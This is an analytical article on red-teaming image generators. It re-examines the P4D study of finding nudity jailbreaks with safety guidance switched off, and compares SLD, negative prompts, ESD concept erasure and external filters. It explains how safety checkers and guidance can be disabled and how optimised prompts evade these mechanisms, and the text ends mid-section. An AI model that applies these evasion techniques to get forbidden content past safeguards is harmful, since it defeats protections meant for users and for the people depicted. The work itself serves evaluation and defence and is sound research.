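# Jailbreak Prompts Found with a Safety Filter Switched Off

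## Safety filters, and why testers switch them off

A prompt found while an AI system's safety mechanism is off may still produce forbidden output when the mechanism is back on. Testing only with the mechanism on may miss that prompt.

A safety mechanism is any component, inside a model or around it, meant to stop the model from producing forbidden output. The guarded version of a system has the mechanism on, and the unguarded version has it off. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets forbidden output from the guarded version. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, found more jailbreaks for image generators when they searched with the mechanism off than with it on. Understanding several of these mechanisms requires a rough knowledge of how an image generator works.

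### How an image generator turns a prompt into a picture

Much of the research on image generators uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that Stability AI released publicly in August 2022. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced its design, latent diffusion.

Training starts from captioned pictures. An encoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and the training program adds random noise to that grid. A neural network called the noise predictor then estimates the added noise from the noisy grid, the step number and the caption. The training error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

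To generate a picture, the program reverses this process, starting from pure random noise. The noise predictor estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a little of it. These steps repeat, typically about 50 times, and then a decoder turns the cleaned grid into a picture. Because the starting noise is random, one prompt can give many different pictures, some forbidden and some not.

A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Cross-attention layers in the noise predictor let each region of the picture use the vectors relevant to it. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the noise predictor has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million.

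One further technique, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At every step the program runs the noise predictor twice, once with the prompt and once with no text, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = E(no text) + s × [E(prompt) − E(no text)]

E is the noise estimate under the given text, and s sets how strongly the prompt influences the result. Chin and colleagues set s to 7.5 wherever their test data did not specify a value. Three of the safety techniques described below are variations on this formula.

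### Four kinds of safety mechanism

Developers train language models to refuse unsafe requests. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, until it tends to decline such requests. This training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so there is no separate refusal component that someone could switch off.

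Image generators have a counterpart in concept removal, which also works by fine-tuning. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a widely used method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD needs no pictures, only a short description of the unwanted concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher, takes two noise estimates from it, and computes a target that points away from the concept:

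target = E(no text) − η × [E(concept) − E(no text)]

The number η sets the strength. A second copy of the model then gets 1,000 small updates that bring its estimate for the concept close to this target. The method has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and suits concepts that users ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

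In many cases, fine-tuning a model to erase a concept only teaches it to avoid something it can still draw. Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) still described concepts erased by ESD as irrecoverable. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of ESD's own authors, contradicted this after testing erased models on ten kinds of object and three art styles. The ESD-x model drew the erased concept in 3.6% of cases when given an ordinary prompt, but inputs optimised against it raised the figure to 21% with one search method and 66% with another. ESD-u did better, at 17% and 32%. Some other methods resisted far more, but they tended to damage the model's ability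 to draw unrelated things.

Guidance during generation leaves the weights alone and changes the arithmetic of each step. The simplest form is the negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. The program puts E(unwanted text) in place of E(no text) in the guidance formula, so that every step moves towards the prompt and away from the unwanted concept. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed a more selective form, known as SLD, which makes three estimates per step instead of two:

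guided estimate = E(no text) + s × [E(prompt) − E(no text) − c]

The correction c is a multiple of E(unwanted text) − E(no text). SLD applies it only to the numbers in the grid where the prompt would otherwise steer the picture towards the unwanted concept, and sets it to zero elsewhere. SLD can also delay the correction for the first few steps to preserve the picture's composition. SLD has four strength settings. For prompts that would have produced nudity, Schramowski and colleagues found that the medium setting produced something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings something closer to a dress.

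They tested all this on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts by real users that seemed likely to produce offensive pictures. Automatic classifiers marked 39% of plain Stable Diffusion's pictures as inappropriate. Negative prompts reduced this to 18%, and SLD reduced it to between 29% and 9%, depending on its strength. The classifiers also flag roughly 9% of harmless pictures, so the strongest setting may have left very few inappropriate ones. However, the people who wrote these prompts were not trying to get round SLD, so a low score is weak evidence that it would stop prompts optimised to do so.

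A guidance-based mechanism changes the picture rather than blocking it, so the user always gets one. Chin and colleagues call the guidance in SLD and negative prompts a "text filter", which is easy to confuse with the last kind of mechanism, the external filter. An external filter is a separate classifier or word list that blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, or an output before it reaches the user.

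Stable Diffusion's external safety filter checks the finished picture. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the published code to work out how it operates. The filter turns the picture into a CLIP vector, compares it with 17 stored vectors that represent sensitive concepts, and blacks out the picture if any of them is too close. The developers had published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All of them concerned sexual content, so the filter did not block violence or gore. The developers had added it only three days before the public release.

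Word lists can miss prompts that sound harmless but produce offensive pictures. Only 1.5% of the I2P prompts counted as toxic in their wording, but the pictures were often offensive. For language models, Xin and colleagues describe a system with one filter on the prompt and another on the answer. They count an attack as successful only if it passes both filters and the answer is harmful.

### Which of them a developer can switch off

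An external filter is a separate program, and turning it off usually takes one setting. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, gives the setting for Stable Diffusion and says it is only for experiments and research, never for anything public-facing. According to *Safety checking*, the commercial host Replicate keeps the filter on for people who use certain image models through its website, but lets developers disable it when they call the models from their own software. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues noticed that the image site lexica.art would generate pictures that the filter normally blocks, apparently without restriction.

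Guidance is as easy to remove as a filter. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, which covers the software library that many people use to run these models, users can read and edit SLD's text list of unwanted concepts and change the strength of its guidance. Chin and colleagues turned SLD off by leaving out the unwanted concept and skipping the correction. Gandikota and colleagues' main argument for ESD is that anyone who has the weights can disable a filter or a guidance step, whereas an erased model has no such step to disable. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) also distinguishes methods that update a model's parameters from methods that only steer it at run time.

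For ESD and for trained refusals, therefore, the unguarded version is a different set of weights. A tester studying ESD can use the original Stable Diffusion, which is public. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a copy from before the refusal training, or one that somebody has retrained to drop the refusals, and an outsider may not have access to either.

Throughout the image research, figures from older models may not apply to newer ones. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that researchers developed most erasure methods on version 1 of Stable Diffusion and similar models, while newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a different architecture, the transformer.

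### Reasons for testing an unguarded version

Some testers switch filters off simply because the filters raise false alarms and replace harmless images with black rectangles. The programming textbook that contains Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker* recommends switching the checker off temporarily during testing for this reason.

Testers also switch off filters for safety reasons. Red-teaming, a term from computer security, means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. A red team can use knowledge and access that an outside attacker may lack, and Chin and colleagues argue that it should use whatever is available, including the ability to switch off parts of the system. If a mechanism hinders the search without fixing the underlying weakness, temporarily switching it off will reveal more faults.

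Switching off the filter can also save computation. An automated search may run the noise predictor thousands of times for a single prompt, and SLD adds an extra estimate to each run. Chin and colleagues left the guidance out of the search in their later experiments on SLD and negative prompts, and gave efficiency as a reason.

A developer may want to know what the model can do by itself, for example to check whether cleaning the training data worked. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images from the data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 hours of graphics processor time. Gandikota and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through both versions and counted 796 pictures with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. A safety filter left on would lower both counts, so comparing them would no longer isolate the effect of cleaning the data.

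Filters also make scoring harder. When an output filter replaces a harmful answer with a stock message, a grader who sees only that message cannot tell whether the model refused or complied and had its answer blocked. Xin and colleagues therefore first record how often an attack gets a harmful answer from the model alone, then separately record how much the input and output filters catch.

### Searching, testing and counting

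Any such test has two phases. In the search phase, testers look for prompts, and in the test phase, they try them on the guarded version. The safety mechanism, which may be any of the four kinds, is off during the search phase in a filter-off search and on in a filter-on search. It is always on in the test phase.

Suppose the owner of an image generator has forbidden teapots. A checker examines each finished picture and blacks it out if it detects one. A tester lists 20 scenes that should include a teapot, such as a kitchen table or a shop window, and looks for a way to word each one so that the picture contains a teapot the checker doesn't detect.

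The tester begins with the checker off. Every attempt gives a visible picture, so the tester can easily see which wordings work, and after some hours has a successful one for 16 of the 20 scenes. The tester then turns the checker back on and runs the 16 wordings again. Ten give black images, and the other six, which are jailbreaks, give pictures of teapots that the checker has failed to recognise.

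The failure rate is the share of test items for which the guarded version produced forbidden output, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. The survival rate is the share of the prompts that worked on the unguarded version which also worked on the guarded one, here 6 out of 16, or 37.5%.

Suppose the tester starts over and searches with the checker on. Most attempts give a black rectangle, which shows that the checker caught something but not how to change the wording. The tester finds working prompts for four scenes and reports a failure rate of 20%. The filter-off search had already shown that the true rate for the same generator and checker is at least 30%.

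Only the failure rate allows this comparison. Every prompt from a filter-on search has already worked on the guarded version, so a survival rate would be uninformative. Even for filter-off searches, the survival rate can mislead on its own. A cursory search that found only two wordings, both of which survived, could have a survival rate of 100% but a failure rate of 10%.

The failure rate also depends on how many pictures the tester generates per prompt. Chin and colleagues generated three and counted the prompt as a success for the attacker if any one was forbidden. A tester who generated ten would probably report a higher failure rate for the same system.

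## The experiment that compared searching with the filter on and off

The teapot figures were made up, but Chin and colleagues made the same comparison on real image generators, with nudity as the forbidden content and a program called P4D (short for Prompting4Debugging) doing the searching. They posted the first version of their paper in September 2023 and published the final one in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

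### How the search works

P4D starts from a prompt that produces a forbidden picture on the unguarded version of a system but only harmless ones on the guarded version. It then searches for a new prompt that produces the forbidden picture on the guarded version.

Generating a finished picture for every attempt would be slow, so P4D compares noise estimates instead. The program compresses the forbidden picture and adds random noise to it. The unguarded model estimates the noise using the original prompt, and the guarded model estimates it using the new prompt. Two models that make the same estimates should arrive at similar pictures, so the search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

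‖E_unguarded(original prompt) − E_guarded(new prompt)‖²

The program keeps both models fixed and changes only the new prompt, in 3,000 small steps. Every 50 steps, it generates a picture from the current prompt and saves that prompt if the picture resembles the forbidden one more closely than any earlier picture did. A search takes 20 to 30 minutes per prompt on two graphics cards.

P4D has two variants. The fixed-length variant starts from 16 random tokens (the words and word fragments that a text encoder reads) and ignores the wording of the original prompt. Its results often look like gibberish. The insertion variant keeps the original prompt and adds a new token after every three existing ones, so a person can still read most of it.

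In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues treat P4D as a special case of a more general search. The general search adds up the difference over all the denoising steps, while P4D samples one step. They say P4D's main weakness is that it needs full access to the guarded model. Chin and colleagues accept that this is restrictive, but they built P4D for developers, who normally have that access to their own models.

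### The systems, the prompts and the scoring

Chin and colleagues tested four guarded systems: ESD, SLD at its two strongest settings (SLD-STRONG and SLD-MAX), and Stable Diffusion with a negative prompt. The negative-prompt system used Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the others used version 1.4. They found jailbreaks for 67% of the nudity prompts that ESD had originally resisted, combining the results of P4D's two variants. This was the highest figure of the four systems. The on/off comparison leaves out ESD because it has no guidance to switch off. The comparison also covers only nudity, although they tried P4D on other offensive content and on two harmless objects, cars and French horns.

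The original prompts came from the 854 nudity prompts in I2P. For each system, Chin and colleagues kept only the prompts that produced a forbidden picture on the unguarded version but not on the guarded one, so every guarded system started with a failure rate of zero. This left 204 prompts for SLD-MAX, 112 for SLD-STRONG and 209 for the negative prompt. The failure rates below are shares of these sets. They are weak evidence of which mechanism is strongest, because each was tested on a different set.

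In the test phase, NudeNet, an automatic nudity classifier, checked whether any of the three pictures from each new prompt was forbidden. People then checked the flagged pictures for false alarms. Chin and colleagues report no such check of the pictures NudeNet passed, so they may have missed some jailbreaks.

### What happened when they switched the mechanism off

In a filter-on search, the program applies the guidance to the guarded model's noise estimate before comparing it with the unguarded model's. In a filter-off search, it leaves the guidance out.

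The percentages in the table are the published failure rates. The last column gives the number of jailbreaks implied by the percentages in the paper's first version, before any correction for false alarms.

| Variant | Guarded system | Original prompts | Filter-on search | Filter-off search | Uncorrected jailbreaks, on → off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | SLD-MAX | 204 | 25.67% | 40.98% | 57 → 90 |
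| Fixed length | SLD-STRONG | 112 | 34.03% | 50.25% | 39 → 57 |
| Fixed length | Negative prompt | 209 | 25.44% | 27.93% | 58 → 63 |
| Insertion | SLD-MAX | 204 | 38.69% | 39.11% | 86 → 86 |
| Insertion | SLD-STRONG | 112 | 37.84% | 42.79% | 43 → 48 |
| Insertion | Negative prompt | 209 | 20.36% | 32.46% | 45 → 71 |

The filter-off search did better in all six published comparisons, but its lead ranged from 0.4 to 16 percentage points. For SLD-MAX with the fixed-length variant, it succeeded on at least 33 original prompts where the filter-on search failed.

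Chin and colleagues named this effect information obfuscation. The mechanism hides weaknesses from a search that runs with it on, and so gives a false sense of safety. In the paper, they hypothesise that this happens because the guidance narrows the range of prompts the search can explore, but in their conference slides they present this explanation as a finding. The experiment counted jailbreaks and did not test any explanation of the counts.

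The paper's "text filter" is this guidance, so the experiment does not show what would happen with an external filter, such as a word list or a checker that blacks out pictures.

### How certain the difference is

The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts. For example, 25.67% of 204 is 52.4. The percentages in Chin and colleagues' 2023 version do correspond to whole numbers. Most of the change between the versions comes from the human check, in which people rejected between 1% and 8% of the flagged pictures from these systems. Lowering each 2023 filter-on figure by the matching rejection rate gives the published figure in five cases and comes within 0.1 points in the sixth.

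The filter-off figures are harder to explain. The paper lists no separate rejection rates for them, but the two versions of the figures imply rates one percentage point below the filter-on rates in all six cases. The paper does not explain this gap, and separate human checks would be unlikely to produce one so regular. The gap matters most for the insertion variant on SLD-MAX, where both searches found 86 jailbreaks before the correction. The published advantage of 0.4 points there comes entirely from the correction, so it is safer to say that the filter-off search won five comparisons and tied one.

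A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a rough idea of which differences could be due to chance. When it is applied to the uncorrected counts (a calculation that is not in the paper), three of the six differences are significant at the usual 5% level: the fixed-length variant on SLD-MAX (z = 3.4) and SLD-STRONG (z = 2.4), and the insertion variant on the negative prompt (z = 2.8). Running six tests makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, and a stricter threshold that allows for this, about 2.6, leaves only the SLD-MAX and negative-prompt results. Even the clearest difference, the 16-point gain on SLD-MAX, is compatible with a true gain of anywhere between about 7 and 25 points.

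This test assumes the two searches used different prompts, but they used the same ones. A paired test would be better, but it requires each prompt's result under both searches, and the paper gives only totals. The six comparisons also overlap because all their prompts come from the same set of 854.

Chin and colleagues also varied the settings of the filter-off search, which helps show whether the difference depends on them. With either 8 or 32 tokens, the fixed-length variant found more jailbreaks on all three systems than the filter-on search had found with 16. But when they matched the new prompt's length to that of the original, the filter-off search reached only 23% on the negative prompt, below the filter-on search's uncorrected 28%. With the insertion variant on SLD-MAX, spacing the new tokens differently gave slightly fewer jailbreaks than the filter-on search. The fixed-length variant's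 advantage therefore looks fairly robust on SLD but not on the negative prompt.

The jailbreaks rarely depended on lucky starting noise. Chin and colleagues ran each one again with ten new sets of noise. On average, the jailbreaks for the two SLD settings produced forbidden pictures in more than nine of the ten runs, and those for the negative prompt did so in more than seven.

An appendix contains two further on/off comparisons. As a simple defence, Chin and colleagues added jailbreaks from their earlier searches to the negative prompt, then searched again. With the fixed-length variant, the search reached 19.62% with the filter on and 25.36% with it off. With the insertion variant, it reached 10.05% with the filter on and 23.44% with it off. Only the difference for the insertion variant is large enough to pass the same rough test.

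These two comparisons also show that a developer who searches only with the filter on can considerably overestimate a defence. With the insertion variant, the stronger negative prompt cut the number of jailbreaks found by filter-on searches from 45 to 21, or by more than half. It cut the number found by filter-off searches from 71 to 49, or by less than a third.

On all three systems, the two filter-on variants together found jailbreaks for more original prompts than either filter-off variant alone. On SLD-MAX, they succeeded for 53% of prompts, against 41% for the better filter-off search. Running two searches takes more computation than running one, but a tester who cannot switch a mechanism off could still find jailbreaks for many more prompts by varying the search.

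### What the search knew about the mechanism

Schramowski and colleagues' SLD needs no extra training, so the "guarded" model in a filter-off search appears to be the same network as the unguarded model. This is an inference from the set-up, and Chin and colleagues do not discuss it. If it is right, the noise comparison contains no information about SLD. The original prompt would already be a perfect solution, because the same network given the same prompt makes the same estimate. The search would only look for other prompts that lead to the same picture, some of which would happen to get past SLD.

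eval-learn's *ASR P4D*, a documentation page for a toolkit that tests concept removal, describes such prompts in similar terms. In one place, it says that searching on plain Stable Diffusion is the only option for mechanisms like SLD, although elsewhere it offers a setting that searches against SLD itself. It describes prompts from the plain model as ones that tend to produce unsafe content from Stable Diffusion generally, without being targeted at the system under test.

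The inference is weaker for the negative prompt. Chin and colleagues say they used version 1.4 for standard Stable Diffusion and version 2.0 for the negative-prompt system. If so, the search compared two different networks even with the negative prompt removed.

The noise comparison is also only part of the search. Every 50 steps, the program uses a picture to choose which prompt to keep. If the mechanism was on for those pictures, a filter-off search still tested its candidates against the guarded version about 60 times. The search would then have produced candidates with the mechanism off but chosen between them with it on.

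The paper does not settle this directly. An appendix says that the pictures used for choosing came from the "safe" model, which suggests that the mechanism was on, but it does not say whether this also held in the filter-off searches. The instructions that Chin and colleagues published with their code describe a single switch, which controls whether the program uses the filter while optimising prompts, but they do not say whether it also affects the pictures. The eval-learn documentation says that each check generates a picture with the protected model, but not whether this is still true when the filter is off.

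One result suggests that the mechanism was on. Chin and colleagues ran the jailbreaks from their filter-off searches on plain Stable Diffusion, with no protection. Only about half of those that had beaten SLD (47% to 56%, depending on the setting and variant) produced a forbidden picture there. Nearly all of them should have worked if the program had used the plain model both to produce and to choose its prompts. If it chose them by their pictures with SLD on, it could easily have kept prompts that work only with SLD on. Of the jailbreaks that had beaten the negative prompt, 85% to 90% also worked on plain Stable Diffusion.

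If P4D was able to choose prompts by how they did against the safety mechanism, its filter-off failure rates may be higher than those an ordinary tester would get by working only on an unguarded version and keeping whatever works there. The paper also gives no survival rate, because it does not report how many of all the prompts found worked on the unguarded version. About half of the jailbreaks for SLD would not count towards a survival rate anyway, since they failed on that version.

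### How much simpler methods achieved

To see how much the optimisation contributed, Chin and colleagues compared P4D with cruder methods. They tried 16 random tokens, the original prompt with random tokens inserted, and the original prompt with its words shuffled. They also adapted Textual Inversion and PEZ, two existing programs that search for text to match given pictures. The versions below learned only from pictures made by the unguarded model and used the guarded model only for the final test.

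All failure rates in this table are uncorrected, because the Textual Inversion and PEZ figures correspond to whole numbers of prompts and so seem not to include the human correction.

| Method | SLD-MAX | SLD-STRONG | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 11.3% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Random tokens inserted | 28.4% | 25.9% | 16.3% |
| Words shuffled | 32.4% | 23.2% | 13.9% |
| Textual Inversion | 13.7% | 35.7% | 8.1% |
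| PEZ | 24.5% | 28.6% | 20.6% |
| P4D, fixed length, filter-on | 27.9% | 34.8% | 27.8% |
| P4D, fixed length, filter-off | 44.1% | 50.9% | 30.1% |
| P4D, insertion, filter-on | 42.2% | 38.4% | 21.5% |
| P4D, insertion, filter-off | 42.2% | 42.9% | 34.0% |

Inserting random tokens without any search got past each SLD setting for more than a quarter of the prompts. After the human check, which rejected more pictures from the crude methods than from P4D, the rate was about 23% for both settings. The published figure for the negative prompt, 18.24%, is probably a copying error, because it is higher than the uncorrected figure and identical to the rejection rate listed for the same test. The usual correction would give about 13%. Many of the original prompts must therefore have been close to getting past the safety mechanisms already, so a small change in wording was enough. A good part of what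 the insertion variant found did not depend on optimisation, whether the mechanism was on or off.

Two of the simple methods also each beat the fixed-length variant of the filter-on search on one system. Shuffling the words did better on SLD-MAX, and Textual Inversion found one more jailbreak on SLD-STRONG. A tester who ran only that filter-on search could have concluded that these systems resisted optimised prompts about as well as scrambled ones. The filter-off search showed that optimised prompts could be much more effective.

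The quality of the search evidently matters as well as whether the safety mechanism is on. Textual Inversion and PEZ searched using only the unguarded model and reached between 8% and 36% on the three systems. P4D's filter-off searches reached between 30% and 51% before correction and beat both programs on every system.

Chin and colleagues attribute P4D's lead over these programs to its use of information from both the unguarded and the guarded model. They base this explanation on results with the filter on, but it fits poorly with their own on/off comparison. The filter-off search left the safety mechanism out of the noise comparison and still did at least as well in every case, so information about the mechanism cannot have helped much at that stage. It may have helped in choosing which prompts to keep.

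A second version of PEZ, which used the guarded model's noise estimates, did worse than the original on all three guidance-based systems (22% against 25%, 22% against 29%, and 12% against 21%) and better on ESD (27% against 12%). This gives a little more support to the idea that a guidance-based mechanism can hinder a search. However, the two versions also optimise different things, so the guidance may not be the reason.

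### Whether anyone has repeated it

The on/off comparison appears to have no published replication or re-analysis as of October 2026. Hsu and colleagues discussed P4D soon after its release but left it out of their experiments because it cannot attack online services whose models are private. The toolkit described by eval-learn includes P4D and a setting that turns the safety mechanism off during the search, but its documentation contains no results.

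Repeating all six comparisons would take 2,100 searches of 20 to 30 minutes each, or 700 to 1,050 hours on one pair of the graphics cards that Chin and colleagues used. A repeat would resolve most of the doubts about the original if researchers recorded the outcome for each prompt and stated whether the mechanism was on when the program chose between candidates. They would still need to test newer models to learn much about current systems, since both versions of Stable Diffusion in the experiment date from 2022.

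## Why a search without the filter can find prompts that beat it

Chin and colleagues showed that filter-off searches usually found more jailbreaks, but did not test why. The safety mechanism may limit which prompts a search can reach, or make the feedback that guides the search less useful. Either would explain why filter-on searches find so few jailbreaks. Prompts from a filter-off search may still work with the filter on because the guarded and unguarded versions share most of their parts, or because the mechanism may not react to unfamiliar wording. Some altered prompts will also get past it by chance. Simple arithmetic shows why both finding prompts and getting them past the filter matter.

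### How many prompts have to survive

The yield of a filter-off search is the share of test items for which it finds a jailbreak:

filter-off yield = share of items with a working prompt on the unguarded version × survival rate

Suppose a filter-off search finds working prompts for 80 items out of 100, and a filter-on search finds jailbreaks for 25. The filter-off search yields more jailbreaks if more than 25 of its 80 prompts (about 31%) still work with the filter on. If half of them do, it has 40 jailbreaks, but if only a fifth do, it has 16.

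A strict filter that is independent of the model can therefore reverse the result. Suppose a separate checker catches nine out of ten forbidden pictures, whatever prompt produced them. Only 8 of the 80 prompts found with the filter off would get past it. A search with the filter on can concentrate on the kinds of picture the checker misses, so it might still find 25 jailbreaks, about three times as many.

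If the tester generates three pictures per prompt and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one picture gets past the checker is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. That gives about 22 jailbreaks, and a fourth picture raises the number to about 28. The filter-on search would probably find more jailbreaks with extra pictures too, so a fair comparison needs the same number of pictures per prompt for both searches.

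The formula counts only prompts that also work on the unguarded version, which matters for Chin and colleagues' results. With the fixed-length variant on SLD-MAX, 50 of the filter-off search's 90 jailbreaks also worked on plain Stable Diffusion, fewer than the 57 jailbreaks the filter-on search found in total. Without the jailbreaks that failed on plain Stable Diffusion, the filter-off search would have come second in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the insertion variant on the negative prompt, where it would still have led by 60 to 45. These counts are calculated from percentages in the paper, before any correction for false alarms.

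P4D did not search for prompts that worked on both versions, and a search that did might find more. But for SLD, at least, some prompts produce a forbidden picture with the guidance on and a harmless one with it off, and high survival alone cannot explain them.

### A smaller range of prompts

Chin and colleagues hypothesize that guidance narrows the range of prompts a search can explore. They also use this hypothesis to explain why P4D did better against ESD than against the three guidance-based systems. With guidance on, P4D's two variants produced failure rates of 51% and 47% in ESD and between 20% and 39% in the other systems. With guidance off, the fixed-length variant reached 50% on SLD-STRONG, about the same as on ESD. This fits the hypothesis, although each system had its own set of prompts.

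Taken literally, guidance doesn't rule out any prompts. Both searches use the same vocabulary and could in principle arrive at any sequence of tokens. However, guidance does change what the search is aiming for. P4D tries to make the guarded model's noise estimate match the unguarded model's. Suppose that both are the same network, that the program applies ordinary guidance to the unguarded estimate, and that the safety mechanism is a negative prompt. Putting the guidance formulas into the comparison and solving for the new prompt gives:

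E(new prompt) = E(original prompt) + (1 − 1/s) × [E(unwanted text) − E(no text)]

With s at 7.5, the factor in front of the square brackets is 0.87. The new prompt has to do what the original did and also push strongly towards the forbidden concept to cancel out the negative prompt. Few prompts, if any, may do both. With the guidance off, the last term disappears, and the search only needs to find a prompt that acts like the original.

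Chin and colleagues do not give this derivation or say whether the program applied guidance to the unguarded estimate. If it didn't, the new prompt would have to lean even more towards the forbidden concept. Either way, the more concrete hypothesis is that a search with the filter on has a harder target.

A researcher could check this by taking the jailbreaks from a filter-off search and measuring their error in the filter-on comparison. If the error is high even though the prompts produce forbidden pictures, the filter-on search was moving away from prompts that work, as the hypothesis predicts. If the error is low, the filter-on search would have favored those prompts but failed to find them, which would count against the hypothesis and suggest a problem with the search signal.

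A search can miss many jailbreaks even with the guidance off. Chin and colleagues ran the fixed-length variant this way with 8, 16 and 32 tokens. On SLD-MAX, no single length succeeded for more than about 44% of the original prompts, but the three together succeeded for 66%, so each search had evidently found only some of the possible jailbreaks.

### Obfuscated gradients

Chin and colleagues compare their result to obfuscated gradients, an idea from research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. To find one, an attacker usually follows the gradient, which measures how each small change to the picture would affect the classifier's error. A defence can look strong because it spoils the gradient, even though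 the classifier's weaknesses remain.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on this effect, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the other partly. Some included an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. A third group put the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

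To attack defences with no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues kept the defence running when they computed the classifier's answer, but replaced it with a simpler, smoother function when they computed which way to change the picture. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many steps. One of the defences converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. With this defence, the classifier still labelled 50% of pictures correctly under an earlier attack, but none under the new one.

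This technique keeps the defence in one of the two calculations, so it is not the same as switching the defence off. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the simpler function in both calculations, which removes the defence from the search entirely. That version failed against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Their main technique therefore gives little support to the idea that a search does better without the defence. P4D's filter-off search may have been closer to their main technique, if the filter was still on when the program chose between prompts.

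An appendix to the same paper describes a closer parallel, involving a detector meant to recognise adversarial examples by their position among neighbouring pictures. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took the detector into account, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and looked for pictures that the classifier would get wrong with high confidence. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered pictures as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. However, they had also changed the attack to seek high confidence. Ignoring the detector was not enough, because it did catch less confident examples.

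*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports results for attacks that use an undefended model. The classifiers under attack were trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. The attacks altered 10,000 pictures with a quick method that computes the gradient only once. The table shows how often three of the classifiers gave the wrong label.

| Model under attack | Attack using its own gradient | Best attack borrowed from another model |
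|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, defended | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, defended | 21.4% | 31.0% |

Direct attacks caused far more errors than attacks borrowed from another model when the target was undefended, but fewer on both defended models. The nearest equivalent of a filter-off search is an attack on the defended Inception v3 that uses the gradient of the undefended Inception v3. Under this attack, the defended model mislabeled 35.6% of pictures. It mislabels about 22% without any attack, so the borrowed attack added about 14 percentage points, compared with only 5 for the direct attack.

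Tramèr and colleagues then repaired the direct attack by moving each picture a small random distance before computing the gradient. The error rate on the defended Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, far higher than with any borrowed attack. The borrowed attacks had shown that something was wrong with the direct one, but the best attack still used the defended model. For image generators, a better search with the filter on might likewise outperform the search with it off.

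Whether guidance spoils gradients depends on its formula, and two features of SLD might spoil them. First, SLD corrects a number in the grid only if the difference between two noise estimates is below a threshold, so a tiny change to the prompt can switch the correction on or off. Second, Schramowski and colleagues describe a cap on the correction's strength (their printed formula would set a minimum instead, probably a misprint). When the cap applies, changing the prompt no longer changes the strength.

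At the SLD-MAX setting, though, the threshold is 40 times higher than at SLD-STRONG, so almost every number in the grid should receive the full correction. The correction is then nearly constant, and a constant does not disturb the gradient. A negative prompt has no threshold. If jumps at the threshold were the main cause, the filter-off search should have had its clearest advantage on SLD-STRONG, but it had it on SLD-MAX and the negative prompt. Guidance may still cause a search to get stuck, but the usual form of gradient obfuscation does not fit these results well.

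Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and P4D's results resemble two of them. One is that attacks that ignore the defence do better than attacks that use it. The other is that random changes succeed where a directed search does not. In P4D, shuffling the words beat the fixed-length filter-on search on SLD-MAX. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that these signs do not fit every case and are not a conclusive test. It would be more informative to repair the gradient while keeping the guidance on. If the repaired search still found no more jailbreaks than the ordinary filter-on search, an obfuscated gradient would be an unlikely cause.

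### What the guarded and unguarded versions share

A prompt that works on one version of a system may work on the other because the two versions share most of their parts. SLD changes neither the text encoder nor the noise predictor, so a prompt has the same vectors and the same basic noise estimate in both versions. ESD changes the noise predictor, but the changed model can still draw much of what the original could.

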